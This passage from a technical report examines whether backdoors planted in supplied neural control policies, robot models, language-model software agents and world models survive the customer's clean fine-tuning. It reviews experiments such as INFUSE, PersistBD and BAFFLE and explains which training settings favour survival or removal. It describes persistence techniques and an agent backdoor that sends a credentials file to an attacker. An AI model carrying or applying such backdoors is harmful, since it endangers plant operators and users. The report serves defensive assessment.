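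Clean training could plausibly strengthen a backdoor. In the tank example, suppose the target action is to hold the inflow valve fully open, and the new site draws more liquid than the vendor's simulator did. Fine-tuning then teaches the policy to open the valve wider in general, and some of that shift may carry over to inputs that contain the trigger. If the target action were to shut the valve, the same training would tend to weaken the backdoor.

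Kurita and colleagues tested the idea on a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. They planted backdoors using reviews from another source, fine-tuned the model on clean reviews as a customer would, and measured how often the trigger made it call a negative review positive. With a simple backdoor, the rate was 100% when the attacker's reviews came from Yelp or Amazon but only 14.5% when they came from IMDb, compared with 4.2% for an untampered model. Training the IMDb version to discourage a negative product raised its rate to 99.8%. The operator can't rely on having data the attacker has never seen, because rough knowledge of the task may be enough to prepare for fine-tuning.

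The formula describes one small step, and the gradients change as training goes on. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the reasoning to a whole run of plain gradient descent, with an upper bound on how much the loss on an earlier task's training data can rise. The bound consists of the accumulated products, with their sign reversed, and a correction that depends on the squares of the learning rates.

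The backdoor can be treated as the earlier task. With a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and 50,000 steps, the learning rates add up to 5 and their squares to only 0.0005, so the gradient products matter far more than the curvature correction unless the loss is very sharply curved. If these products stay at zero throughout fine-tuning, the backdoor can survive a long run almost unchanged.

Many developers use Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so that weights with small gradients still move. The product then has to use the actual update in place of g_c, as in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026). This can change the result. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each slope, so it treats the clean gradient (−1, 2) as (−1, 1), and a step that would have left the backdoor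 alone now erodes it. A zero product is therefore fragile if it comes from terms cancelling out. It is much more robust if every clean slope in the relevant part of the network is zero, because Adam then has nothing to rescale.

### Units that clean data never activate

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is silent if its sum is negative on every clean input. Small changes to a silent unit's weights don't affect the policy's outputs on clean data, so the gradient of the clean loss with respect to those weights is exactly zero.

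If the response to the trigger runs through units that are silent during normal control, there is no reason for fine-tuning to change their weights. Catastrophic forgetting happens when training overwrites weights that two skills share. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) likewise notes that the potential for interference is lowest when examples share the fewest weights. The path that InfrectroRL reserves through a policy similarly stays inactive on ordinary inputs.

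Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed this explanation in *Fine-Pruning* after fine-tuning backdoored networks that recognized faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. They tested an ordinary kind of backdoor, which relied on units that were mostly dormant on clean inputs, and a second kind that used the same units as normal recognition. If the explanation were complete, fine-tuning would remove the second kind much more easily. For faces and speech, the attack success rate below is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigned to the attacker's chosen answer. For traffic signs, it is the proportional loss of accuracy.

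| Task | Mostly dormant units: before → after fine-tuning | Shared units: before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Speech | 77% → 43.5% | 78% → 52% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

Only the traffic-sign result fits this explanation well. In the face network, fine-tuning removed both backdoors, and in the speech network, the one in shared units survived slightly better. One likely reason is that the researchers identified dormant units by their average activity in a single layer, so some may have responded to a few clean inputs. Even if a dormant unit's own weights stay fixed, fine-tuning may change the earlier layers that feed it or the later layers that use its output, and the trigger may then stop working.

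Another result in the same study supports the explanation more strongly. Deleting the dormant units before fine-tuning cut the success rate of the ordinary traffic-sign backdoor to 28.8%, compared with 92.1% after fine-tuning alone, so those units evidently contained much of the backdoor.

All of their networks used ReLUs to classify images or sound. A control policy might use a smooth function such as tanh, which has no range where both its output and its slope are exactly zero. Clean data would then produce at least small gradients in every unit, which Adam could enlarge. An assessor should ask the vendor which kind of unit the policy uses before relying on the silent-unit argument to conclude that a backdoor would or would not survive fine-tuning.

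### How weight decay treats a silent unit

Many training recipes also shrink the weights slightly at each step to keep them from growing too large. This shrinkage is the only change to a silent unit's weights, and its size depends heavily on how the software applies it. The figures below are idealized calculations, not measurements, and assume a unit that stays silent on all clean data, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a run of 50,000 steps.

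AdamW, a common version of Adam, applies decoupled weight decay, which means it shrinks the weights separately from the gradient. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, part of a widely used training library, each step subtracts the learning rate times the decay setting times the weight. With a decay of 0.01, a step removes one millionth of the weight:

(1 − 0.0001 × 0.01)^50,000 ≈ 0.95

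After 50,000 fine-tuning steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, weight decay leaves about 95% of a weight that receives no gradient. A unit's incoming and outgoing weights both shrink, so its effect on the next layer falls to about 90%. Each weight would take almost 700,000 steps to halve. At PyTorch's default learning rate, which is ten times higher, 61% of the weight would remain after 50,000 steps.

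The older method is L2 regularization, which adds the decay setting times the weight to the gradient. In plain gradient descent this has the same effect as decoupled decay. Inside Adam it doesn't, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. For a silent unit the added term is the whole gradient, and Adam divides it by its own recent size. The result is about 1 whatever the decay setting, so each step subtracts roughly the learning rate:

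1 ÷ 0.0001 = 10,000 steps

A weight of 1 therefore reaches zero after about 10,000 steps, a fifth of the way through the run. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because Adam's running average of the gradient's size lags behind as the weight shrinks and because stray gradients from clean data would slow the decay.

| Setting | What remains of a silent weight of 1 after 50,000 steps |
|---|---|
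| Frozen layer | 1 |
| Adam without decay | 1 |
| AdamW, decay 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Plain gradient descent, L2 of 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Adam, L2 of 0.01 | About 0 |

PyTorch's documentation page *Adam* lists a default weight decay of zero, so the second row applies to an operator who keeps the default. The page also explains that optimizers skip a weight that has no gradient but still take a step when the gradient is zero. Freezing a layer normally stops the software from calculating a gradient for it, so decay doesn't change its weights either.

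A training record that lists only "weight decay 0.01" could describe either of the last two rows, because software libraries often call L2 regularization weight decay, as Loshchilov and Hutter point out. The number can also mislead, because their original formula does not multiply the decay by the base learning rate. Under that formula, a setting of 0.01 would remove 1% of a weight at every step and nearly all of it within 500 steps. An assessor needs the optimizer's name and the software version as well as the setting.

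Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, observed the difference in real training. They trained a seven-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and counted the filters (feature detectors) that had stopped responding to any training image. With Adam, about 70% of filters had stopped responding under L2 regularization and about 40% under decoupled weight decay, at similar accuracy. On a harder set with 100 classes, the shares were 47% and 3%. With regularization turned off, the network lost almost no filters.

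These runs started from scratch and lasted around 400,000 steps, mostly at ten times the learning rate in the example, so the percentages do not predict the effect of a short fine-tuning run. The effect was also sensitive to batch size and optimizer. Larger batches preserved more of the rarely used filters, because those filters received useful updates more often. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that keeps track of large past gradients, cut the share of inactive filters on the 100-class set from 47% to 13%.

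Adam with L2 regularization might therefore help clean a supplied policy, but the same shrinkage can erase legitimate responses to rare plant states. Suppose the vendor trained the tank's policy to close the inflow quickly if the pump that draws liquid from the tank stops, because the level would otherwise soon reach the 3 m trip. If the pump never stopped in the operator's data, the units that handle this event may be inactive throughout fine-tuning, and their weights would then shrink as fast as a backdoor's.

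Average performance may not reveal the damage from strong decay. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier research in which removing features specific to one class barely changed overall accuracy, although accuracy on that class could fall sharply. An operator who uses strong decay would have to test the rare states separately, and should not routinely rely on the safety instrumented system to handle a stopped pump.

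### What favours survival

A backdoor is more likely to survive in parts of the network that fine-tuning barely changes. In the robot models that Zhou and colleagues attacked, fine-tuning changed the large vision and language components 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. A layer's position can also matter. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that fine-tuning text models removed backdoors in the higher layers, near the output, but left those in the first layers intact. Frozen layers do not change at all. Operators may freeze layers to save computing time or to protect the vendor's training from a small local dataset, but doing so also preserves any backdoor in those layers.

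Fine-tuning may also change the whole network very little because the policy already works well. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) gives this explanation for why ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove strong backdoors from image classifiers. A backdoored model already fits clean data, so the clean loss and its gradient are small and the weights change only slightly. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, cites that study and separate tests in which fine-tuning different parts of the network was also largely ineffective. The weights of a tank policy that holds 2 m on its first day at the new site would likewise change little. This is a problem for operators because the products that need the least adaptation are the most attractive to buy.

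A backdoor is more likely to survive fine-tuning when the run is short or the dataset is small. Fewer steps leave less time for the effect of a negative product to add up, or for decay to shrink silent weights. A small dataset covers fewer operating conditions, so it activates fewer units and is less likely to contain anything that resembles the trigger. In the tank example, a week of steady logs at 2 m would contain almost nothing beyond small valve corrections.

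The backdoor's initial strength also affects whether it survives. If the policy already responds to the trigger with near certainty, the backdoor loss can rise a long way before the target action fails. Zhan and colleagues identify initial strength and the product of the gradients as the two main influences, and both were associated with higher survival in their experiments with a method called PersistBD. They leave open whether longer training or different data would eventually remove the backdoors.

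Fine-tuning changes weights, so it can't be expected to remove behaviour stored elsewhere. A hidden rule could be in the program that prepares sensor readings for the policy or the program that carries out its commands. It can also be part of the network's design, meaning how its layers connect and what operations they perform. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes image classifiers whose backdoors survived even training from scratch on new data, although a network could learn during training to cancel a design that reacted too often to clean inputs. An operator who fine-tunes a policy with the vendor's own code should review that code separately.

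### What favours removal

Fine-tuning is more likely to remove a backdoor when it changes the weights a lot. A higher learning rate or a longer run moves the weights further, and so does a site that differs greatly from the vendor's simulator, because the policy then starts with a high clean loss. Adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning has a similar effect. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg point out that with enough noise the network must lose the backdoor, since this amounts to training from scratch. But that much noise also erases the vendor's legitimate training, and nobody knows in advance how much is enough for a particular policy.

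Removal is also more likely if the backdoor shares features with normal control. Every clean example that uses those features then produces a gradient in the weights the backdoor needs. Training on these examples may damage the backdoor, but this is not guaranteed because the product could still be zero or positive. In the speech network in *Fine-Pruning*, for example, more than half of the triggers still worked after fine-tuning even though the backdoor shared units with normal recognition.

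The tank's policy might have less room for a backdoor than a robot model with billions of weights. It has three inputs and could be quite small, so its units may each have to serve many operating conditions. But a vendor can supply a much larger network than the task needs, and the spare units could be inactive on clean data. Engineers can count these units by running clean data through the policy and recording which ones never respond. A high count doesn't prove tampering, because networks without backdoors have inactive units too.

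Fine-tuning data that happen to contain the trigger together with the correct action do the most to remove a backdoor. The backdoor's units then become active during fine-tuning, and the loss directly penalizes the target action. Kurita and colleagues similarly argue that a common word is a poor trigger in text because fine-tuning is likely to overwrite it, and because it would also set off the backdoor in unrelated sentences. An attacker who hopes that a plant will produce the trigger by itself therefore needs a pattern that is rare enough to be missing from the fine-tuning data but common enough to occur later. Logs that include start-ups, shutdowns, sensor faults and unusual product grades make such a pattern harder to find.

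Fine-tuning can also strengthen the backdoor if it trains the policy to imitate logs recorded while the supplied policy was in control. If the trigger appeared by chance during recording, those logs may pair it with the target action, whereas logs recorded under manual control or the old controller would pair it with a sensible one. Reinforcement learning is less likely to strengthen the backdoor because it reinforces actions according to their reward, but only if the reward penalizes the harm that the target action causes.

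## What experiments show about fine-tuning a supplied policy

In principle, fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, leave it intact or strengthen it, depending on the gradients. Researchers have tested this on image classifiers, simulated robots, one real robot arm, and language models that operate software. Each time, they put a backdoor into a model, trained the model further on clean data as a customer would, and measured how much of the backdoor remained. The results ranged from removal after a single pass through the data to almost no change.

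### Early tests on traffic signs and simulated robots

In 2022 Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared three backdoors in the same kind of image classifier. They trained it on 19,829 photographs of German traffic signs, then acted as the customer and fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of Belgian signs. The backdoors differed in where the attacker put them:

- BadNets tampers with the training data, so the network learns the backdoor along with its normal job.
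- Handcrafted changes the weights of a network that has already finished training.
- The architectural backdoor is part of the network's design and needs no trained weights.

The researchers measured triggered accuracy, the share of signs a network classifies correctly when the trigger is in the picture. A working backdoor keeps it low. Triggered accuracy recovered after one pass through the Belgian data with Handcrafted, but took many passes to recover with BadNets. The architectural backdoor still worked after long fine-tuning.

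The Handcrafted result is a mildly encouraging sign that fine-tuning might also remove InfrectroRL, the attack on Atari policies, because both attacks edit the weights of a finished network. But the Handcrafted backdoor may have been easy to remove because it was weak to begin with. On a separate set of photographs in ten classes, the best Handcrafted network still classified 19.6% of triggered images correctly. The BadNets network classified 10.1% correctly, about the rate expected from guessing.

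Architectural backdoors are harder to remove by fine-tuning but easier to find. According to Bober-Irizar and colleagues, such a backdoor needs a direct path from the network's input to its output with no trainable weights that could cancel it, and an engineer can look for that path in the network's definition. Their version also could not make the network produce an output the attacker chose. Loading the vendor's weights into a network built from the operator's own code should remove this kind of backdoor, because no part of it is in the weights.

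*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested control policies trained by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards without trying any actions itself. A vendor that trains on plant logs might work the same way. In the paper's scenario, the attacker alters a tenth of a shared dataset, and anyone who trains a policy on that dataset gets a backdoored policy.

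The researchers used four simulated tasks and nine learning algorithms. In three tasks, the policy moved a walking or hopping robot using 11 or 17 sensor readings, and the trigger changed three of those readings to values within their normal range. In the fourth, Carla-Lane, the policy kept a car in its lane using a small camera image. To imitate a customer's fine-tuning, the researchers trained each policy further on clean records it had not seen, a tenth as much as in the original training. They then showed it the trigger once every 20 steps. The table gives the average return (the total reward in a run).

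| Task | Return without trigger | Return with trigger | Average loss from trigger | Change in triggered return after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,796 | 1,703 | 39.2% | +3.4% |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,847 | 2,934 | 23.4% | +8.1% |
| Walker2D | 2,172 | 1,522 | 29.9% | −0.9% |
| Carla-Lane | 167 | 128 | 17.2% | +1.2% |

On Hopper, fine-tuning raised the return with the trigger by 3.4%, from about 1,700 to about 1,750. Removing the backdoor would have brought it back to about 2,800, the return without the trigger. The trigger had little effect on untampered policies, so the losses came from the backdoor rather than from the odd readings themselves.

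The robot experiment is the closest of these to process control. Like the tank's policy, the robot policies had few inputs and set continuous outputs, and the backdoor still survived fine-tuning. This result weakens the hope that having few inputs prevents an attacker from planting a backdoor.

The fine-tuning probably changed the weights little, though, because the clean records came from the same tasks and datasets as the original training. Gong and colleagues' strongest test, which showed the trigger for 20 consecutive steps, cut returns by 47% to 65%, but their fine-tuning experiment used only the spaced-out trigger.

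The averages also include some policies that never worked, and a trigger can't make those much worse. One algorithm averaged −300 on Half-Cheetah, where the best untampered policy scored 4,706.

### INFUSE, a backdoor built to outlast fine-tuning

Unlike the attacks above, INFUSE, which Zhou and colleagues developed for robot models, takes the customer's later fine-tuning into account. They first fine-tuned untampered models on several groups of tasks and recorded how much each part of the network changed. They then trained the backdoor into the parts that had changed least, the large vision and language components, and kept everything else fixed. Finally, they fine-tuned the tampered model on clean data, as a customer would.

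Most of the tests used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. The backdoor was inserted during training on one collection of tasks, and the clean fine-tuning used four others, called Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10. On OpenVLA-7B, INFUSE had an average attack success rate of 95.3% after fine-tuning, compared with 31.7% for BadVLA, the earlier attack. Without the trigger, the INFUSE model completed 95.0% of its tasks and an untampered model completed 96.4%, a gap few customers would notice.

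INFUSE was less well hidden in π0.5, another robot model. Its attack success rate was 85.9%, compared with 45.2% for BadVLA. But without the trigger, the INFUSE model's success rate averaged 90.7%, while an untampered model's was 96.8%. A buyer who could also test an untampered copy might notice the six-point difference.

### What the robot ASR measures

These figures use Zhou and colleagues' formula, which gave INFUSE 96.6% on the Spatial tasks. On the same tasks, the BadVLA model succeeded 54.0% of the time with the trigger and 92.4% without it. An untampered model succeeded 96.2% and 96.9% of the time:

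ASR = (1 − 54.0 ÷ 96.2) × (92.4 ÷ 96.9) = 0.439 × 0.954 = 41.8%

The ASR formula counts any failed task, whether or not the robot makes the motion the attacker wanted. Zhou and colleagues plotted the path of the robot's hand with the trigger in view, before and after clean fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the path departed clearly from the normal one. Afterwards, it had moved part of the way back but still diverged. The attacker's chosen motion had therefore faded somewhat while the ASR stayed high. The 95.3% figure measures how reliably the trigger makes the robot fail, not how precisely an attacker could choose the failure. In a plant, that precision may determine whether the result is a bad batch or an overflow.

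The formula can also give a positive ASR when no attack remains. In one experiment, the tampered model completed 76.0% of the Object tasks without the trigger and 77.5% with it, so the trigger did no harm. The formula still gives an ASR of 15.3% because it compares the model with a healthy one, and the model had become worse overall. The same effect inflates some of BadVLA's scores. On the Goal tasks its ASR was 22.9%, but the trigger lowered the model's success only from 75.5% to 67.8%, about a tenth. An ASR of 10% or 20% may mean that fine-tuning removed the backdoor completely.

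### Why the location mattered, and what resetting weights achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested their explanation by putting the backdoor into different parts of OpenVLA-7B and then fine-tuning each version on clean data. The average ASR afterwards was:

- 95.3% with the backdoor in the parts that fine-tuning changes least
- 42.2% with the backdoor spread through the whole model
- 10.8% with the backdoor in the parts that fine-tuning changes most

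The lowest figure comes from the experiment with the phantom 15.3%, so the true effect was probably close to zero. This is the best direct evidence that a backdoor's persistence depends on whether fine-tuning changes the weights that hold it. In the ordinary case, where the attacker doesn't think about location and the backdoor ends up throughout the network, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor a lot but didn't make it safe.

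The study favors the attacker in one way, because when the researchers measured which parts of the model changed least, they included the same four groups of tasks that they later used to simulate the customer's fine-tuning. A real attacker would have to guess the customer's tasks. That may not be hard, since the vision and language components changed much less than the rest. But the experiment does not show how well INFUSE would work against a customer whose fine-tuning was quite different.

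The comparison with BadVLA is also somewhat unfair, because BadVLA assumes the attacker has some influence over the customer's training, and Zhou and colleagues tested it without any. Even so, its backdoor did not always fade. On π0.5's Goal tasks, BadVLA had an attack success rate of 72.5% after fine-tuning, close to INFUSE's 82.8%.

The researchers also tried a defence that audits changes in the weights and resets a share of the model's modules. Resetting 5% of them lowered INFUSE's attack success rate from 95.3% to 94.6%, and resetting 20% lowered it to 90.4%. Clean success also fell, from 95.0% to 93.2% over the same range.

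INFUSE uses the modules that change least during fine-tuning, so an audit of the modules that changed most would check the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest looking instead for modules that change unusually little. That could narrow the search but would be weak evidence of tampering, since the same modules barely change in an untampered model.

### The real arm

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on a Franka Research 3, a robot arm with seven joints. Its three tabletop tasks were knocking an object over, covering one with a towel, and putting one in a box. The trigger was an everyday object, such as a mug, on the table. After clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate averaged 79.8% for INFUSE and 36.6% for BadVLA.

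Those percentages come from models that usually failed even without the trigger. The untampered model succeeded only 29.3% of the time, and the INFUSE model 28.3% without the trigger. In the box task, the INFUSE model's success rate was 18% without the trigger and 2% with it, which the formula converts to an ASR of 88.9%. The trigger therefore removed 16 successes in every 100 attempts, on a robot that already failed 82 of them. No factory would commission a robot that fails this often. The experiment shows that the backdoor works through real cameras and motors after fine-tuning, but its conditions were far from those of a robot in service.

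Some of the simulated results have the same problem. The researchers fine-tuned a third model, SpatialVLA-4B, on the Bridge dataset and tested it on four tasks in the SimplerEnv simulator, where INFUSE averaged 91.7%. On three of the four tasks, the untampered model succeeded less than 30% of the time. The fourth result is more convincing because the tampered model put an eggplant in a basket in 96% of attempts without the trigger and in none with it.

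*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) gives a second measurement on a version of OpenVLA, with 500 clean and 500 triggered episodes per setting. The attacker had tampered with 1% of the training data. The study's own measure of attack success (TSR) was 86.4% before any repair. Clean fine-tuning reduced it to 77.4% after 1,000 steps and 73.4% after 5,000.

The robot's ordinary success fell as well, from 95.2% to 94.6% and then 90.2%. The study attributes part of the drop in TSR to the robot becoming clumsier overall. Longer fine-tuning was therefore not worthwhile in this case, because the last 4,000 steps reduced clean performance more than they reduced the attack's success. This backdoor was in weights that the model also used for normal work. Zhou and colleagues' whole-model version, which was in the same kind of weights, lost more than half its effect, but the two studies define attack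 success differently, so the gap may not mean much.

### Agents built on language models

The most detailed record of what happens to a backdoor over successive stages of training comes from language models. Zhan and colleagues studied software agents, which are language models that fix programs by editing files and running commands. In their scenario, a customer obtains a model with a backdoor and trains it in two stages, first with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 recorded solutions and then with reinforcement learning that rewards it for solving new problems. The trigger is a code comment, and the target action is a command that sends a credentials file to an outside server.

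Their ASR is the share of 100 triggered test cases in which the agent issued that exact command. This is much stricter than the robot measure, because an agent that merely became confused would score zero.

On the model with 7 billion parameters, the attack success rate was 100% at release, 20% after supervised fine-tuning and still 20% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also changed the rate little in the other two models, from 8% after supervised fine-tuning to 7% at 3 billion parameters, and from 7% to 8% at 30 billion. With only 100 test cases, each of these one-point changes is a single case.

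The researchers then prepared the backdoor for further training, without access to the customer's data, using PersistBD, which strengthens a backdoor and aligns it with the direction clean training is likely to take. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 74% after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The corresponding rates were 37% and 36% on the 30-billion-parameter model, and 21% and 22% on the smallest model. Preparation raised the success rate at every size, but by very different amounts.

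Reinforcement learning left the backdoor intact in almost every run and sometimes strengthened it. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in a task, the prepared backdoor's attack success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 34% to 42%. In an earlier experiment, in which the attacker's and customer's data overlapped slightly, an ordinary backdoor's success rate rose from 51% to 70%. Zhan and colleagues do not know why.

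The reinforcement learning stage was too small to show that reinforcement learning generally leaves backdoors intact. Supervised fine-tuning made 3,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.00005, while reinforcement learning made 150 at a rate of at most 0.0000005. The number of updates multiplied by the learning rate was therefore at least 2,000 times larger for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still had some effect, since it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on real programming problems. But the result may not apply to a plant that trains a policy by reinforcement learning for weeks at a higher rate.

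A side experiment may be more useful to operators than the headline figures. Zhan and colleagues kept fine-tuning the 7-billion model with the ordinary backdoor:

| Further supervised fine-tuning | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| 3,100 updates on the same recordings | 20% | 17% |
| 800 more updates on the same recordings | 17% | 16% |
| 3,100 updates on 4,871 new recordings | 17% | 2% |

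The last two rows start from the same saved model. Further training on the old data barely weakened the backdoor, while training on new data almost removed it. The comparison is imperfect because the new recordings showed failed attempts while the old ones showed successes, and the researchers did not establish that the model still did its job afterwards. They also did not test new data on the prepared backdoor. The result still fits the expectation that data covering more situations affects more of the network. An operator with a week of logs from steady operation would probably gain more by adding logs of a start-up and a shutdown than by training on the same week ten times.

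The agents' performance on clean tasks raises doubts about how well hidden these backdoors were. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 benchmark problems before the researchers inserted the backdoor and 20 afterward. Any customer who compared the backdoored model's score with the published one would have noticed the drop. The backdoored 7-billion-parameter model also issued the malicious command in 5% of clean test cases at release, although Zhan and colleagues saw no false triggers in the reinforcement-learning stage. A controller that fully opened a valve in 5% of ordinary situations would fail commissioning.

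In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already tested whether backdoors survive fine-tuning in agents that browse websites and handle customer requests. In one scenario, a developer downloads a tampered model and fine-tunes it on clean data. The attack succeeds if the agent sends private user information to the attacker's server. They report that, as they expected, the attack remained effective after fine-tuning. They also found that reinforcement learning that rewarded task completion made the agents better at their ordinary work without removing the backdoor.

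Both studies found that backdoors lasted through reinforcement learning. Their results appear to differ on supervised fine-tuning, which removed most of the ordinary backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that Boisvert and colleagues built their base models from heavily tampered data, which may have made the backdoors stronger and harder to remove. Their tests were also small. The customer-service experiment used 25 airline tasks and three runs, so each task accounts for four percentage points of a run's result.

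### How far this carries over to controllers

The reasoning about gradients applies to any network that learns by gradient descent, and the commercial situation is the same, so it is reasonable to expect the same broad pattern in a controller. Fine-tuning on clean data should weaken a backdoor that wasn't designed to survive it, but not reliably remove it. A backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning should persist better.

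The percentages from language models do not carry over to control policies. A language model has billions of weights and reads text, where an attacker can place an exact string. The tank's policy might have a few thousand weights and takes in only three noisy readings. A robot or plant also reacts to what the policy does, so the trigger may disappear as soon as the process starts to move. Zhou and colleagues give this as one reason older attacks do poorly on robots.

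The target action also differs, because an agent either sends the file or doesn't, whereas a valve can open partway. Suppose the backdoor originally opened the tank's inflow valve fully, and fine-tuning weakened it so that the trigger now opens the valve to 70%. Under a test that counts only the exact target action, the ASR is zero. But the valve still admits 14 litres a second while 10 leave, so the level rises 2 mm a second and goes from 2 m to the 3 m trip in 500 seconds instead of 200. A useful persistence test on a controller has to record how far the action moved and how the process responded, as well as the ASR.

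For these reasons, BAFFLE deserves more weight than its age suggests for questions about a plant. The language-model results are most useful for what they show about the order of training stages and the value of fresh data.

### Simple controllers, and the missing test on a plant

Burbano and colleagues, who put backdoors into PID controllers and a second classical design called LQR, did not test what happens when an engineer retunes the controller on clean data. Their method of calculating the gains suggests an answer. For PID, the software picks the three gains that bring the loop's recorded response closest to the desired one, plus a penalty on large gains:

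total = mismatch with desired response + λ × (Kp² + Ki² + Kd²)

This calculation doesn't use the supplied gains, so rerunning it on clean data should remove the backdoor. That is closer to training a network from scratch than to fine-tuning it. But if the same compromised data logger provides the new data, the recalculation puts the backdoor back, and in one of the tests tampering with 10% of the data was enough to create a strong effect. An engineer who only makes small manual adjustments to the supplied gains might also leave much of the backdoor in place.

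The penalty offers some protection even when the data are tainted. Burbano and colleagues' backdoor makes the controlled system strongly amplify disturbances at one frequency, so they measured the system's largest amplification in decibels. A suitable penalty cut it from 3.3 to 0.93 dB in the PID cruise controller and from 7.96 to 3.67 dB in the PID lane-keeping controller. With LQR, it fell from 5.44 to 0 dB in lane keeping but stayed at 14.31 dB in cruise control. They attribute the difference to the design method, which penalizes the PID gains directly but affects the LQR controller only through intermediate quantities.

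All of their tests involved vehicles. They expect the attack to extend to industrial automation, but note that on a closed site the trigger would have to come through internal sensor measurements, because an outsider can't drive past to activate the backdoor.

None of the studies in this section tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning in a controller for a chemical process, a power system or a building. An assessor of such a controller therefore has no measured survival rate to use, and should distrust any rate taken from the robot or language-model work, whether a vendor cites the 20% figure as reassurance or a consultant cites the 95% figure as a warning.

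### The results side by side

The attack column mixes different measures, so its figures are comparable only between rows from the same study. Arrows follow the order of training, and a dash means the study gives no number for the stage before fine-tuning. Figures in brackets are for an untampered model.

| Model and backdoor | Clean training afterwards | Attack success, before → after | Clean performance |
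|---|---|---|---|
| Sign classifier, Handcrafted | German to Belgian signs | Gone after one pass | At least 75% accuracy before fine-tuning |
| Sign classifier, BadNets | Same | Fades slowly | Same |
| Sign classifier, architectural | Same | Stays | Same |
| Robot and driving policies, BAFFLE | A tenth of original training, same tasks | Trigger costs 17–39% of return → little changed | 0.3–9.6% below untampered, before fine-tuning |
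| OpenVLA-7B, BadVLA | New simulated tasks | – → 31.7% | 87.1% (96.4%) |
| OpenVLA-7B, INFUSE | New simulated tasks | – → 95.3% | 95.0% (96.4%) |
| π0.5, INFUSE | New simulated tasks | – → 85.9% | 90.7% (96.8%) |
| SpatialVLA-4B, INFUSE | Different dataset | – → 91.7% | 40.8% (42.7%) |
| OpenVLA on real arm, INFUSE | Tabletop tasks | – → 79.8% | 28.3% (29.3%) |
| OpenVLA, 1% tampered data | 1,000, then 5,000 steps | 86.4% → 77.4% → 73.4% | 95.2% → 94.6% → 90.2% |
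| 7-billion agent, ordinary backdoor | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 100% → 20% → 20% | 4.3% → 6.7% → 9.0% |
| 7-billion agent, PersistBD | Same | – → 74% → 76% | 1.0% → 7.7% → 9.0% |
| 30-billion agent, ordinary backdoor | Same | 100% → 7% → 8% | 6.7% → 5.3% → 4.7% (33.7%) |
| 30-billion agent, PersistBD | Same | – → 37% → 36% | 5.3% → 5.7% → 5.3% (33.7%) |

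## When the vendor supplies a world model or training code instead of a policy

An operator who distrusts a supplied policy can train one from scratch instead. The new policy can't inherit a backdoor from supplied weights, but its training may still rely on a vendor's world model or code. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts how a system will respond to actions. If someone has built false predictions into it, training a policy on them can create a backdoor. Altered training code can also create one.

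Process plants are closer to this arrangement than to buying a finished policy. The appliedAI and Imubit designs described earlier both use the vendor's tools to build a neural model of the plant from its data, then train a controller on that model. Robotics is moving the same way. *Cortex 2.0*, a 2026 system for industrial robots, plans with a world model and scores the plans with a module that its developers train on deployment records and then freeze.

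### Two ways to use a world model

*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor can pass from a world model into a controller that somebody else trains. Its world models consist mainly of an encoder, which turns each observation into a compact internal state, and a predictor, which estimates the next state after a given action. For the tank, the encoder would take in the level, inflow and outflow readings, and the predictor might estimate what happens over the next ten seconds if the valve opens to 60%.

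One use of a world model is to replace the ordinary simulator in reinforcement learning, so that a policy trains on futures the model predicts. A reward predictor scores each predicted result. The finished policy takes internal states as input instead of raw sensor values, so the operator still needs the vendor's encoder after they stop using the predictor.

The other use is planning, which needs no trained policy but keeps the whole world model in use during operation. At every step, a program generates many possible action sequences, and the model predicts where each would lead. The program ranks the sequences by how close their predicted outcomes are to the goal, searches again around the best ones, and carries out the start of the best sequence it finds.

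### How clean training arrives at the bad action

The experiments used much the same threat model as Zhou and colleagues, except that the attacker altered a world model instead of a policy. The operator chose the goal, supplied clean data and ran its own training or planning code. When it trained a policy, it also replaced the supplied reward predictor with one it trained itself.

The altered model's encoder maps any observation containing the trigger to one particular internal state, similar to those that occur in normal operation. Around that state, the model falsely predicts that the target action will keep the process steady and that every other action will lead to a bad condition from which the process can't recover. The model contains no rule that links the trigger directly to the target action.

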